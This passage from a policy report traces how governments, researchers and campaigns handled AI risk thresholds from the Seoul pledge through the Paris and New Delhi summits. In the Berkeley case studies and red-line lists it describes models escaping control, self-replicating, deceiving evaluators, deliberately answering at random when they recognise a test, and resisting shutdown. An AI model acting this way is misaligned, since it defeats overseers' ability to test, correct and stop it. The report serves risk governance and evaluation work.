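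In a joint foreword, the French and British technology ministers, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, presented the report as a foundation for discussions in Paris and did not mention thresholds, although both their governments had signed the pledge.

### Did any government make its own proposal?

No government appears to have published a proposal in response to the pledge. The United States came nearest in October 2024, when the Biden administration issued a National Security Memorandum directing federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An accompanying framework gave guidance on where unacceptable risk begins. But these were instructions to American agencies about AI in national security, and the administration did not offer them to other governments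 as a threshold for companies developing frontier models.

The EU already had its compute threshold, and the United States had one of 10^26 operations. Officials had chosen both figures before the Seoul summit and did not intend either one to mark the point where risk becomes severe.

Later descriptions of the pledge suggest that no official proposal existed. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), which advertised the OECD and the UK institute's panel at the Paris summit, still called the pledge an "ambition" to identify thresholds. Almost a year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quoted the ministers' wording and observed that there was still "no single authoritative and universally accepted set" of such thresholds. One government could have drafted thresholds that did not meet that description, but the people working most closely on the subject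 would have had to overlook the draft.

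## What thresholds did academics and civil-society groups recommend?

Academics proposed specific thresholds, which officials had not done. Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the most detailed set in the months before the Paris summit. Three civil-society groups asked the governments and hosts meeting in Paris to agree on thresholds or start work on them. In September 2025, a campaign that was launched at the United Nations called for international red lines and suggested that states endorse the first of them in New Delhi.

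### The Berkeley paper

Deepika Raman and four colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* as a template for companies and governments. They held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, published a draft that month and discussed it at an online workshop on 16 December. People from companies, universities, civil society and government took part, though they did not necessarily endorse the result. The final version came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

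The team defined intolerable risks as those of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, system failure or an unintended chain of events. This definition is much broader than the two examples ministers gave at Seoul. The November draft had covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After the workshops and a new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the team added harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination and job losses.

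The final version has eight categories of risk. The table shortens the thresholds recommended for each.

| Category | A model's risk is intolerable if |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack. |
| Cyber operations | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes targets that attackers had not been able to reach. |
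| Model autonomy | It can copy itself or escape its developer's control, do open-ended work on critical steps in improving AI models, substantially speed up research in AI or robotics, or help develop offensive autonomous weapons. |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm and could spread quickly. |
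| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. |
| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal content, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations. |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes. |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live. |

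The thresholds on weapons, autonomy and deception mostly describe what a model can do, so a company could test for them before release. The last two, on bias and mass impoverishment, depend partly on what happens to people afterwards. Although a bank can check a credit-scoring model for bias in advance, nobody can observe mass impoverishment until the technology is in wide use, which fits poorly with the team's aim of preventing intolerable outcomes instead of reacting to them.

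The toxicity threshold is very low if taken literally, because a model crosses it by complying with a request for illegal content. The team also writes that users can "trivially" get around virtually all current safeguards. If so, almost any capable model would pose an intolerable risk under this threshold.

Most of the thresholds have no numbers. The team suggests that regulators choose them, which is the hard part, and gives a template in which a model speeds up AI development by "y%" and makes a loss of control "z%" more likely.

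The team also says it does "not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes". It treats a threshold as a point before a red line. For example, if self-replication were a red line, the threshold should be several levels lower, so that developers have time to act. The consequences of passing a threshold are less clear. In one place, the team describes intolerable risks as "absolute", with no benefit that could justify them. Elsewhere, it says some thresholds should lead only to stronger risk management, not a halt.

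### How to choose a threshold

Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds. They argue that evidence about AI risks is scarce and that waiting for better evidence would leave the public unprotected, so whoever sets a threshold should err on the side of safety. Several of their principles explain how.

One recommendation is to leave a margin of safety. The team would set a threshold where a model's help becomes "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For a model whose weights anyone can download, the threshold might be half the level of a human expert. Developers can't withdraw such a model after release, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. For the same reason, the team says some thresholds should ignore safeguards. This is close to the ministers' wording at Seoul, which also concerned risk before mitigation, whereas the companies had promised to count safeguards.

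Another principle is to compare a model with an appropriate base case. The team warns that using models already on the market as the baseline lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose a rule allowed each model to raise an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points over the previous one. After six releases, the chance could be 30 points higher, even if every company followed the rule. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI avoids this problem.

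The team also wants companies to look for small effects without fearing the result. If any measurable increase in danger counted as intolerable, a company would have a reason to run weak tests. A small increase should instead lead to more testing and more work on safeguards.

The paper allows a developer to compare either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold, but advises repeating the trial with more participants if the interval includes the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 25 points and a trial finds an average increase of 18, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28, the average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it.

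Thresholds can also reflect how well society could defend itself. Software companies can often patch a weakness quickly, while new physical defences against a pathogen take longer and cost more. The team therefore suggests that a firm limit may be appropriate earlier for weapons of mass destruction than for cyberattacks.

The Berkeley team does not want to leave risk tolerance to companies. It cites a 2024 survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. This is consistent with the OECD-backed survey's finding against company control. The team would have regulators set the acceptable level of harm and developers prove that their models stay below it. Regulators would need enough technical staff to check the proof.

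### The case study on weapons

In a case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the team used its principles to turn the general threshold in the table into something a company could test.

1. **Describe the dangers.** A model might give novices faster access to expert knowledge, help experts create new threats, or support an attacker from the first design to the final use. It might also work with specialised scientific software. The team cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours.
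2. **Find something to measure.** The probability of a catastrophic attack is too uncertain. Even for accidental laboratory releases, one estimate put a resulting pandemic at anywhere from once in 560 years to once in 13,000, and critics disputed the assumptions behind it. The team therefore measures "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting an attack.
3. **Choose the base case.** For attackers with little training, this is usually the web. For skilled attackers, the tester should also consider specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not online.
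4. **Run a trial.** One group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, and another uses the internet and the model. Experts then rate the plans for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.
5. **Compare the difference with the threshold.** The team offers three versions, depending on what the experts rated.
6. **Look for combinations.** A model that knows a lot about pathogens is more dangerous if an attacker can pair it with another that is good at planning. A model that can deceive its testers may appear safer than it is.

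The table shows the three versions in the fifth step. The scores in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the experts rate | Threshold | Example of a model that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that an attempted attack succeeds | An increase of at least 25 percentage points | The chance rises from 10% to 35%. |
| The accuracy, completeness or similar quality of a plan | An increase of at least 25 points on a 100-point scale | The score rises from 40 to 65. |
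| Performance compared with human experts | The model closes half the gap between novices and experts, and the gain is at least 10 points | Novices score 20, experts score 60, and novices with the model score 40. |

A model poses an intolerable risk if it reaches the threshold at any relevant stage of an attack. A company could therefore find the risk intolerable because the model helps with acquiring a pathogen, even if it is useless for releasing one.

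The Berkeley team took the figure of 25 from the AI company Anthropic, which had a "yellow line" at a 25-point gain in accuracy and a "red line" at a model that brings a non-expert up to expert level. Using the yellow line means acting earlier than Anthropic's red line requires, but the team did not derive the number from how many attacks or deaths society should accept. The result is a numerical capability threshold, because it leaves out how many people will attempt an attack. The team calls these recommendations provisional.

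The number refers to an absolute increase, so it is less cautious than it may appear. A model that raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 25% makes success 25 times as likely but stays below the first threshold, because it adds only 24 percentage points.

Applying the threshold to each stage separately can also give odd results. Suppose that an attack has five independent stages and a novice has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%:

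0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

A model that adds 24 points at every stage never reaches the threshold, but raises the overall chance to about 22%:

0.74^5 ≈ 0.22

A model that adds 25 points at only one stage does reach the threshold, although the overall chance rises to just under 5%. A tester could avoid this by estimating success for the whole attack as well as for each stage. Even so, governments can debate and correct the case study because it specifies what to measure, what baseline to use, and how large an increase is too much.

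### Deception and misinformation

The second case study covers models that deceive their evaluators. It concerns the ministers' other example of severe risk, evasion of human oversight. Such deception also affects every other threshold, because a model that hides its knowledge of pathogens could pass a test on weapons.

Raman and colleagues are highly confident that developers should not let a model become capable of "substantially and persistently" deceiving its evaluators. They are less confident about how to test for this, because methods for detecting deception directly are immature. They suggest testing instead whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. If it is right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, they would treat the risk as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model's aims match its developer's.

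That margin is small enough for chance to matter. On a 100-question test, a model that guesses would score 60 or more about 3% of the time, and on a ten-question test it would get at least six right about 38% of the time. More seriously, the team points out that a deceptive model could recognise the test and deliberately answer at random, so a low score would prove little.

In the third case study, on misinformation, the team recommends different limits for different uses and doesn't give a general number. Wrong advice on house plants does less harm than wrong advice on medicines, even if the model makes mistakes equally often. The team says regulators should keep the model out of sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, where both the risk and the uncertainty are high.

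### Requests to the Paris summit

The Berkeley team wrote for regulators and developers in general. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank on emerging technology, addressed the countries attending the summit. In CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan reminded them of the Seoul Ministerial Statement and made four requests:

1. Agree that the world needs standard international thresholds for advanced AI, with each country promising to help develop them after the summit.
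2. Adopt interim thresholds and update them as knowledge improves.
3. Agree on the meaning of terms such as "frontier AI", "alignment" and "control", with a working group to write the definitions.
4. Commit to creating national AI regulators by the end of 2025 and have them apply international safety standards.

The second request came closest to what the ministers had planned at Seoul. Behrens and Özcan proposed combining an upper limit on training compute with three capabilities as warning signs: helping to synthesise biological material, self-replication, and altering and improving one's own code. They called these "interim qualitative risk thresholds", but three are capability thresholds and the fourth is a training compute threshold.

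The proposal was short and left important details open. Behrens and Özcan cited the existing EU and US compute figures without choosing one. They also didn't specify how much help with biology would be too much, or whether a model had to pass the compute limit as well as show a dangerous capability. Experts would have turned the thresholds into numbers later. Behrens and Özcan defended this approach by citing radiology and food safety, where regulators have relied on expert agreement when experimental data were limited.

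Because no institution was in charge of thresholds, they also proposed that the summit series itself set and revise them. It might later hand the work to the network of AI safety institutes or an international organisation. Their model for national regulators was civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines what a regulator should do and each country decides how to organise its own.

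A second request came from a consultation run in partnership with the summit. The citizens' half ran online from 16 September to 4 November 2024 and drew 11,661 participants, according to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The 15 ideas listed as popular did not include thresholds, but they did include closer monitoring of AI's expansion, with some participants asking to keep AI under human control. A proposal to stop using AI altogether divided participants.

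The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, consulted more than 200 people from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reported strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight" and for a report card on whether companies keep their commitments. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) later listed AI risk thresholds among the consultation's main areas of concern.

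According to Raman and colleagues, the full consultation report came out in January 2025 and called on the summit's participants and the network of AI safety institutes to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary commitments. It also called for a roadmap showing developers and evaluators how to apply the thresholds. Much like the ministers' plan at Seoul, the report left this work to others, but with about a month or less before the summit.

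The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published its final recommendations on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit, after sending interim ones in November. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) asked the French hosts to establish red lines on five risks: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assistance with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The institute said leading experts from China and the West were already converging on these.

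These are topics for red lines more than actual red lines. "Cyberattacks", for instance, could mean a model that writes one malicious email or one that can shut down a power grid without human help. The hosts would have had to draft each limit before other governments could accept it.

The institute also wanted France to bring the OECD's work on thresholds and the companies' Seoul commitments into the EU's code of practice, which could have connected voluntary thresholds to law. It asked the hosts to collect the companies' safety frameworks well before the summit and publish them for scrutiny. It urged the summit and the international community to codify red lines on three of the five risks, but its recommendations to "all participating governments" did not mention thresholds or red lines.

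### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The second round began on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the Global Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

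Several signatories were already involved in the debate on thresholds, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell, a co-chair of the OECD's expert group; and Yi Zeng, who had asked for interoperable thresholds after Seoul. Senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals.

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in French) urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They asked for clear, verifiable and robustly enforced limits that build on companies' voluntary commitments and bind all developers of advanced AI to common rules.

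The campaign's examples fall into two groups. Some prohibit ways of using AI:

- giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving people into thinking that an AI system is human

Others concern what an AI system does or is able to do:

- helping to develop weapons of mass destruction
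- replicating or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation
- continuing to run when people have lost control of it and need to shut it down

A ban on a use applies mainly to whoever deploys the system, while a ban on a behaviour also applies to the developer and is closer to the thresholds the Seoul ministers had in mind.

The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", but some of its examples only set conditions on acceptable use. A system may replicate itself if a person authorises it, and the ban on autonomous weapons applies only where human control is missing. Negotiators would still have to define "explicit authorisation" and "meaningful control".

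The campaign does not endorse specific red lines, leaving scientists and diplomats to define them in talks. This probably made it easier to gather signatures from people who disagree about details, but it also meant that governments received a goal and a deadline without an agreed text.

Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries, attended by government representatives from countries including Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. The organisers report that the same six areas of concern came up "independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Because the same campaign convened all the workshops, their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement among unconnected meetings would be. It is also much easier to agree on areas of concern than on limits.

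The campaign's organisers wrote in its questions and answers that states "could use" the February 2026 summit in New Delhi to endorse initial red lines, as one step in a longer process. These red lines would turn the companies' Seoul commitments into "shared risk thresholds", which governments could then write into national regulation and purchasing rules. The organisers addressed the suggestion to states in general and did not ask the Indian hosts to do any drafting.

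The organisers hoped the UN's own dialogue on AI governance would then define a set of red lines in July 2026. By the end of that year, they envisaged either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. Both fall short of the signatories' demand for an agreement on working, enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

### Could a declaration have adopted them?

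A summit declaration is a few pages of general text that dozens of governments have to accept. It can state a principle, give a task to a body, or include a limit that fits in a sentence. The final column shows whether each request could have fit in such a declaration, regardless of whether governments would have wanted to accept it.

| Request | Addressee | Date | Could a declaration adopt the wording? |
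|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues: general thresholds for eight risks | Governments and developers | Draft November 2024, final February 2025 | Partly. The one on deceiving evaluators fits in a sentence, but several others would need redrafting. |
| Raman and colleagues: numerical tests for weapons | Governments and developers | February 2025 | No. They belong in a technical annex. |
| CFG: agree that international thresholds are needed | Countries at the Paris summit | Undated, before the summit | Yes. |
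| CFG: adopt interim thresholds | Countries at the Paris summit | Undated, before the summit | Partly. It names three capabilities but no compute figure. |
| CFG: define shared terms and create national regulators | Countries at the Paris summit | Undated, before the summit | Yes, as a task for a working group and a promise with a deadline. |
| The Future Society: concrete thresholds and a roadmap for using them | Summit participants and AI safety institutes | January 2025 | Yes, as a task, but it supplies no thresholds. |
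| Future of Life Institute: red lines on five risks | French hosts | 6 February 2025 | Partly. It names the subjects but not the limits. |
| Future of Life Institute: bring the OECD's work into the EU code | French hosts | 6 February 2025 | No. The code is an EU matter, so a declaration could only encourage this. |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines: international agreement by the end of 2026 | All governments | 22 September 2025 | Yes, as a goal with a deadline. |
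| *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*: endorse initial red lines in New Delhi | States, at the New Delhi summit | Undated | Partly. Some examples fit in a sentence, but the campaign does not endorse any of them. |

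## What did the Paris summit do with thresholds?

The AI Action Summit in Paris ended on 11 February 2025 with a six-paragraph statement that doesn't mention thresholds, severe risks or dangerous capabilities. The French presidency published it as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025). It mentions neither of the severe risks that ministers had described at Seoul. The word "risks" appears once, in the signatories' promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", such as fabricated news and videos.

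### The sentence on Seoul

In paragraph 5, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The second phrase is the text's only possible reference to the ministers' pledge, but it more naturally refers to the companies' promises. Those were called "commitments" at Seoul, while the ministers had only planned to work on thresholds.

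"Note" is also a weak verb. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes it as "just short of ignoring and far from endorsing". The signatories could have used stronger language for the Seoul plan, as they did for another earlier promise. They "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already agreed to in its Global Digital Compact.

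The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is slightly less approving of the earlier summits. In it, the signatories "underline" (*soulignons*) the summits' role instead of commending it. But it is marked as a translation from English, so the English wording is the better guide to what governments accepted.

A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit can't explain why the statement doesn't mention thresholds, because the Seoul ministers discussed them under the same approach.

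The last paragraph lists four events at which governments could "follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. The signatories did not propose discussing thresholds at any of them.

### What the statement covered instead

The signatories set out six priorities and a few actions to deliver them. The statement does not match actions to priorities, so the pairing in this table is approximate.

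| Priority | Related action |
|---|---|
| Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |
| AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | Continued work on transparency and information integrity |
| Innovation without market concentration | None specific to it |
| Good effects on work and labour markets | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
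| AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Coordination of international governance | The UN dialogue and scientific panel |

Safety is one of seven adjectives in the second row, and the related work is not about dangerous capabilities. The platform for public-interest AI was the most developed of the actions, with nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It was meant to support shared data, computing, training and auditing. The energy observatory's launch date was 10 April, according to Climate Action.

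Outside the statement, France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union led a new Coalition for Sustainable AI, UNEP reported. President Emmanuel Macron's government also secured more than €109 billion in investment pledges, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

One group that could have worked on thresholds met for seven months before the summit. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, much the same partners that the Seoul ministers had planned to involve. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, described the results in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Singh and Verdier).

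The group's task was to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to linguistic diversity. The map included safety frameworks, and "robustness, security and safety" was one of five principles, but the co-chairs did not mention thresholds. They described "inconclusive" exchanges on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, a question that anyone drafting shared thresholds would also have had to settle. The group then reviewed existing governance initiatives, relying on declarations by the organisations running them. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had no means or authority to check those declarations.

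### The leaked draft

Thresholds were already missing from the text eleven days before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, printed a full draft dated 30 January 2025. It quoted the Seoul pledge at length for contrast and pointed out that the draft neither discussed thresholds nor included a plan to develop them later. So nobody removed thresholds from the text during the summit.

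The final statement nearly matched the leaked draft, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called it "identical" after the summit. The organisers replaced "XX countries" with "over 100 countries", and the published version has footnotes that do not appear in the leak. The paragraphs on priorities, governance and safety are otherwise the same.

On 7 February, the Council of the European Union (2025) sent EU delegations a third version of the *Statement*, in which the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leaked draft and the final text, they instead take note of discussions in other international forums. The Council may have circulated an older draft, or negotiators may have changed the sentence and then changed it back. The passage on Bletchley and Seoul is identical in all three versions.

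### Which Seoul signatories signed in Paris

The list of Paris signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes 21 of the 27 countries that had made the pledge at Seoul. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union signed both texts. South Korea, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit, signed in Paris, and so did China, which had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement.

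The Canadian list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French-language release has the same 60 names. An earlier list from the Élysée had 73 entries, but it listed Estonia twice, left out Cambodia and added organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

More countries may have joined later. The Élysée told reporters on the day of publication that others could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Climate Action later counted 61 countries, without naming the additional three. Even if all three were Seoul signatories, the overlap would rise only to 24, with Britain and the United States still absent.

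Signing the Paris statement did not cancel the earlier plan, and a government could consistently support both. Still, 21 governments signed a text that left out the work on thresholds they had hoped to see finished by then. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the public that the statement "builds on the work" of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but said nothing more about thresholds.

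### Why Britain did not sign

Britain said on 11 February that it had not signed the statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Downing Street also denied that Britain was following the United States. The AI minister, Feryal Clark, was vaguer, telling MLex the same day that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with".

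MPs and peers tried for months to get more detail. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), a written answer dated 7 March, said that Britain had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. It also said that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, covering sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce.

On 29 April, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. The science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). A letter to another peer in July, Twycross (2025), repeated the two February objections but did not identify any words.

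Britain mentioned neither thresholds nor the Seoul pledge in these explanations, and its objections about "practical clarity" and "security" would fit many other passages too. The refusal could still have been a protest over thresholds, since Britain had promoted the pledge more than any other country, and a threshold for help with biological weapons would count as a harder question about national security. The eTrade for all analysis interprets the refusal roughly this way, as a sign of unease about a summit that had sidelined AI safety.

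Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, suspected a simpler motive. *AI Action Summit* quotes her telling Computer Weekly that Britain might only be "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Neither comment is evidence of what ministers decided.

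### Why the United States did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the statement, according to Agence Europe. LBC cited reports that American officials disliked references to "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable" AI, and CSIS cited objections to the emphasis on multilateral bodies. Transformer had predicted the problem from a leaked draft, because the draft's language on diversity and inclusion clashed with the new Trump administration's views.

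Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's priorities in his speech, saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). He spoke about opportunity instead and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

The Times reported during the summit that Washington had set three conditions for the wording: no mention of existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity), AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites this report in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. If the report is accurate, the French hosts met only one of the conditions. The final text does not mention existential risk, which was already missing from the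 30 January draft, but it does refer to the environment and several UN initiatives.

Britain and the United States seem to have had nearly opposite objections. Britain asked for more on security, while the Americans complained about words that had little to do with it. Adding thresholds might have addressed the British objection, but it would not have removed any of the words the Americans reportedly disliked.

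### The panel on thresholds

Britain's AI institute and the OECD's AI unit convened a panel at the summit where specialists discussed thresholds in detail. The participants included Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SaferAI, the EU's AI Office, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's online account of the panel mentions no ministers and no proposed threshold for the panel to consider.

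The sharpest disagreement was over the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Sceptics pointed out that frontier AI has a short record of incidents and is general-purpose.

The reply that nuclear power was once new too does not address generality. Even the first reactor designers knew they were building a machine to produce heat and could list the ways it might fail. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything customers will use it for, so a list of failures is harder to complete. A regulator could partly avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each danger, such as an attack with a pathogen, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability.

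The panel valued trials with human subjects for measuring capabilities, both to track known risks and to find new ones. Several participants saw difficulties in translating a limit on risk into a limit on capability. Developers do this in different ways because there is no settled method for modelling how a capability leads to harm.

The panel also found some common ground. Companies' thresholds tend to cover the same three areas:

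- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction

Some participants warned against holding all three to the same standard of evidence. Cybercrime already has victims to count, whereas the risks of autonomy are newer. A regulator that required past incidents before setting any threshold could set one for cybercrime but might have to wait for an accident before setting one for autonomy. Others worried about groupthink, since companies that copy one another's lists can all miss the same danger. They wanted regular reviews that consider a wider range of possible harms.

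The organisers ended with three sets of questions for further research:

1. **Measurement.** How should testers check each type of threshold, and how can they make it harder for companies to manipulate the result?
2. **Coordination.** How can AI specialists and experts from other fields work together and reach agreement?
3. **Response.** What should happen when a model crosses a threshold?

Ministers had left the third question open at Seoul nine months earlier. The organisers said the Paris talks had "started this urgent process" of involving governments, companies, civil society and the public. They invited researchers to write to an address at the British technology ministry.

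Much of the other discussion of extreme risks took place away from the main venue. Ó hÉigeartaigh described presentations in hotels around Paris on security threats and on the company safety frameworks due by the summit. The *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room.

### What Anne Bouverot said about existential risk

Critics blamed this partly on Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI and the summit's chief organiser. Transformer wrote that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Her own words at the opening ceremony were somewhat narrower. She said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to a Xinhua report in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She did not name any risk in that sentence, though Ó hÉigeartaigh understood the opening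 address as dismissing existential risk.

The summit's official press kit, *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, used almost the same contrast for another purpose. Its phrase "shift from science fiction to reality" is part of a passage on demystifying AI for the public. In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot said she saw no evidence at the time of one specific risk, an AI system escaping human control.

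This still clearly disagreed with the Seoul ministers, who had given the evasion of human oversight as one of their two examples of severe risk. It was also consistent with her earlier work. Seven months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that a French government commission she had led largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. The commission suggested that talk of such risks helped justify rules that would protect the dominant companies, many of them American, from new competitors.

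Bouverot did not want to exclude risk altogether. She told AFP, in a report carried by The News International, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," and added that there was a "very real opportunity aspect as well".

### Critics and supporters of the Paris agenda

Transformer was the most specific critic on thresholds, while others objected more generally to the lack of attention to extreme risks. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Stuart Russell, who had co-chaired the OECD expert group behind the consultation on thresholds, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute, whose proposed red lines the hosts had not taken up, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS.

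Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, including through outside evaluators. He did not ask governments to set the thresholds in those plans, so each company could still have chosen its own limits even if the summit had done everything he wanted.

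Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, but she saw promise in the sustainability coalition and the new public-interest foundation. Nick Moës of The Future Society, whose consultation had called for concrete thresholds, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward". He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

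Supporters thought the earlier summits had focused on the wrong problems. The eTrade for all analysis described Paris as a "leap forward" from speculative, long-term dangers to jobs, market power and the public good. A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the turn away from "far-fetched risks" of AI escaping human control, but accepted that AI models pose real risks to national security and cybersecurity. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital was less interested in the wording of any declaration. He told Computer Weekly that the summits that matter are those that result in "institutions, money, change and delivery".

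Bracken has a point about the Seoul pledge, which had come with neither an institution nor money. But dividing dangers into speculative and present ones does not settle whether governments should set thresholds. Companies already treated AI help with biological weapons as a practical concern, and a major developer had raised its own rating of that risk before the summit. A government could agree with Bouverot about loss of control and still want a limit on such help.

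The worry about dominant companies is more relevant, because requiring every developer to run expensive tests would burden a start-up more than Google. That is a reason to choose carefully which models a threshold covers, for example by testing only those that took the most computing to train. It is a weaker reason to have no threshold at all, especially for a danger that a small company's model could also pose.

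Thresholds were more likely left out because governments would have struggled to agree on them than because the broader agenda left no room. CSIS noted that the large number of countries in Paris made consensus much harder than at Bletchley. The summit statement had room for a sentence between the observatories and the UN dialogue asking the AI safety institutes to continue the work.

Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized Paris but did not want the next host to restore the Bletchley agenda. He argued that mixing extreme risks with economic growth, diversity and social harms would strain relations between the people working on each and produce watered-down texts. He preferred a separate process on the most advanced models, beginning with Britain and the United States, which had the strongest testing institutes and most of the leading companies. A narrower focus might also be easier for the US government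 to accept. He still wanted governments to agree on red lines, but outside the summits.

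## What did the New Delhi summit do with thresholds?

Governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration that contains no thresholds and no plan to develop any. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The 90 countries that endorsed it include 25 of the 27 whose ministers had planned at Seoul to propose thresholds.

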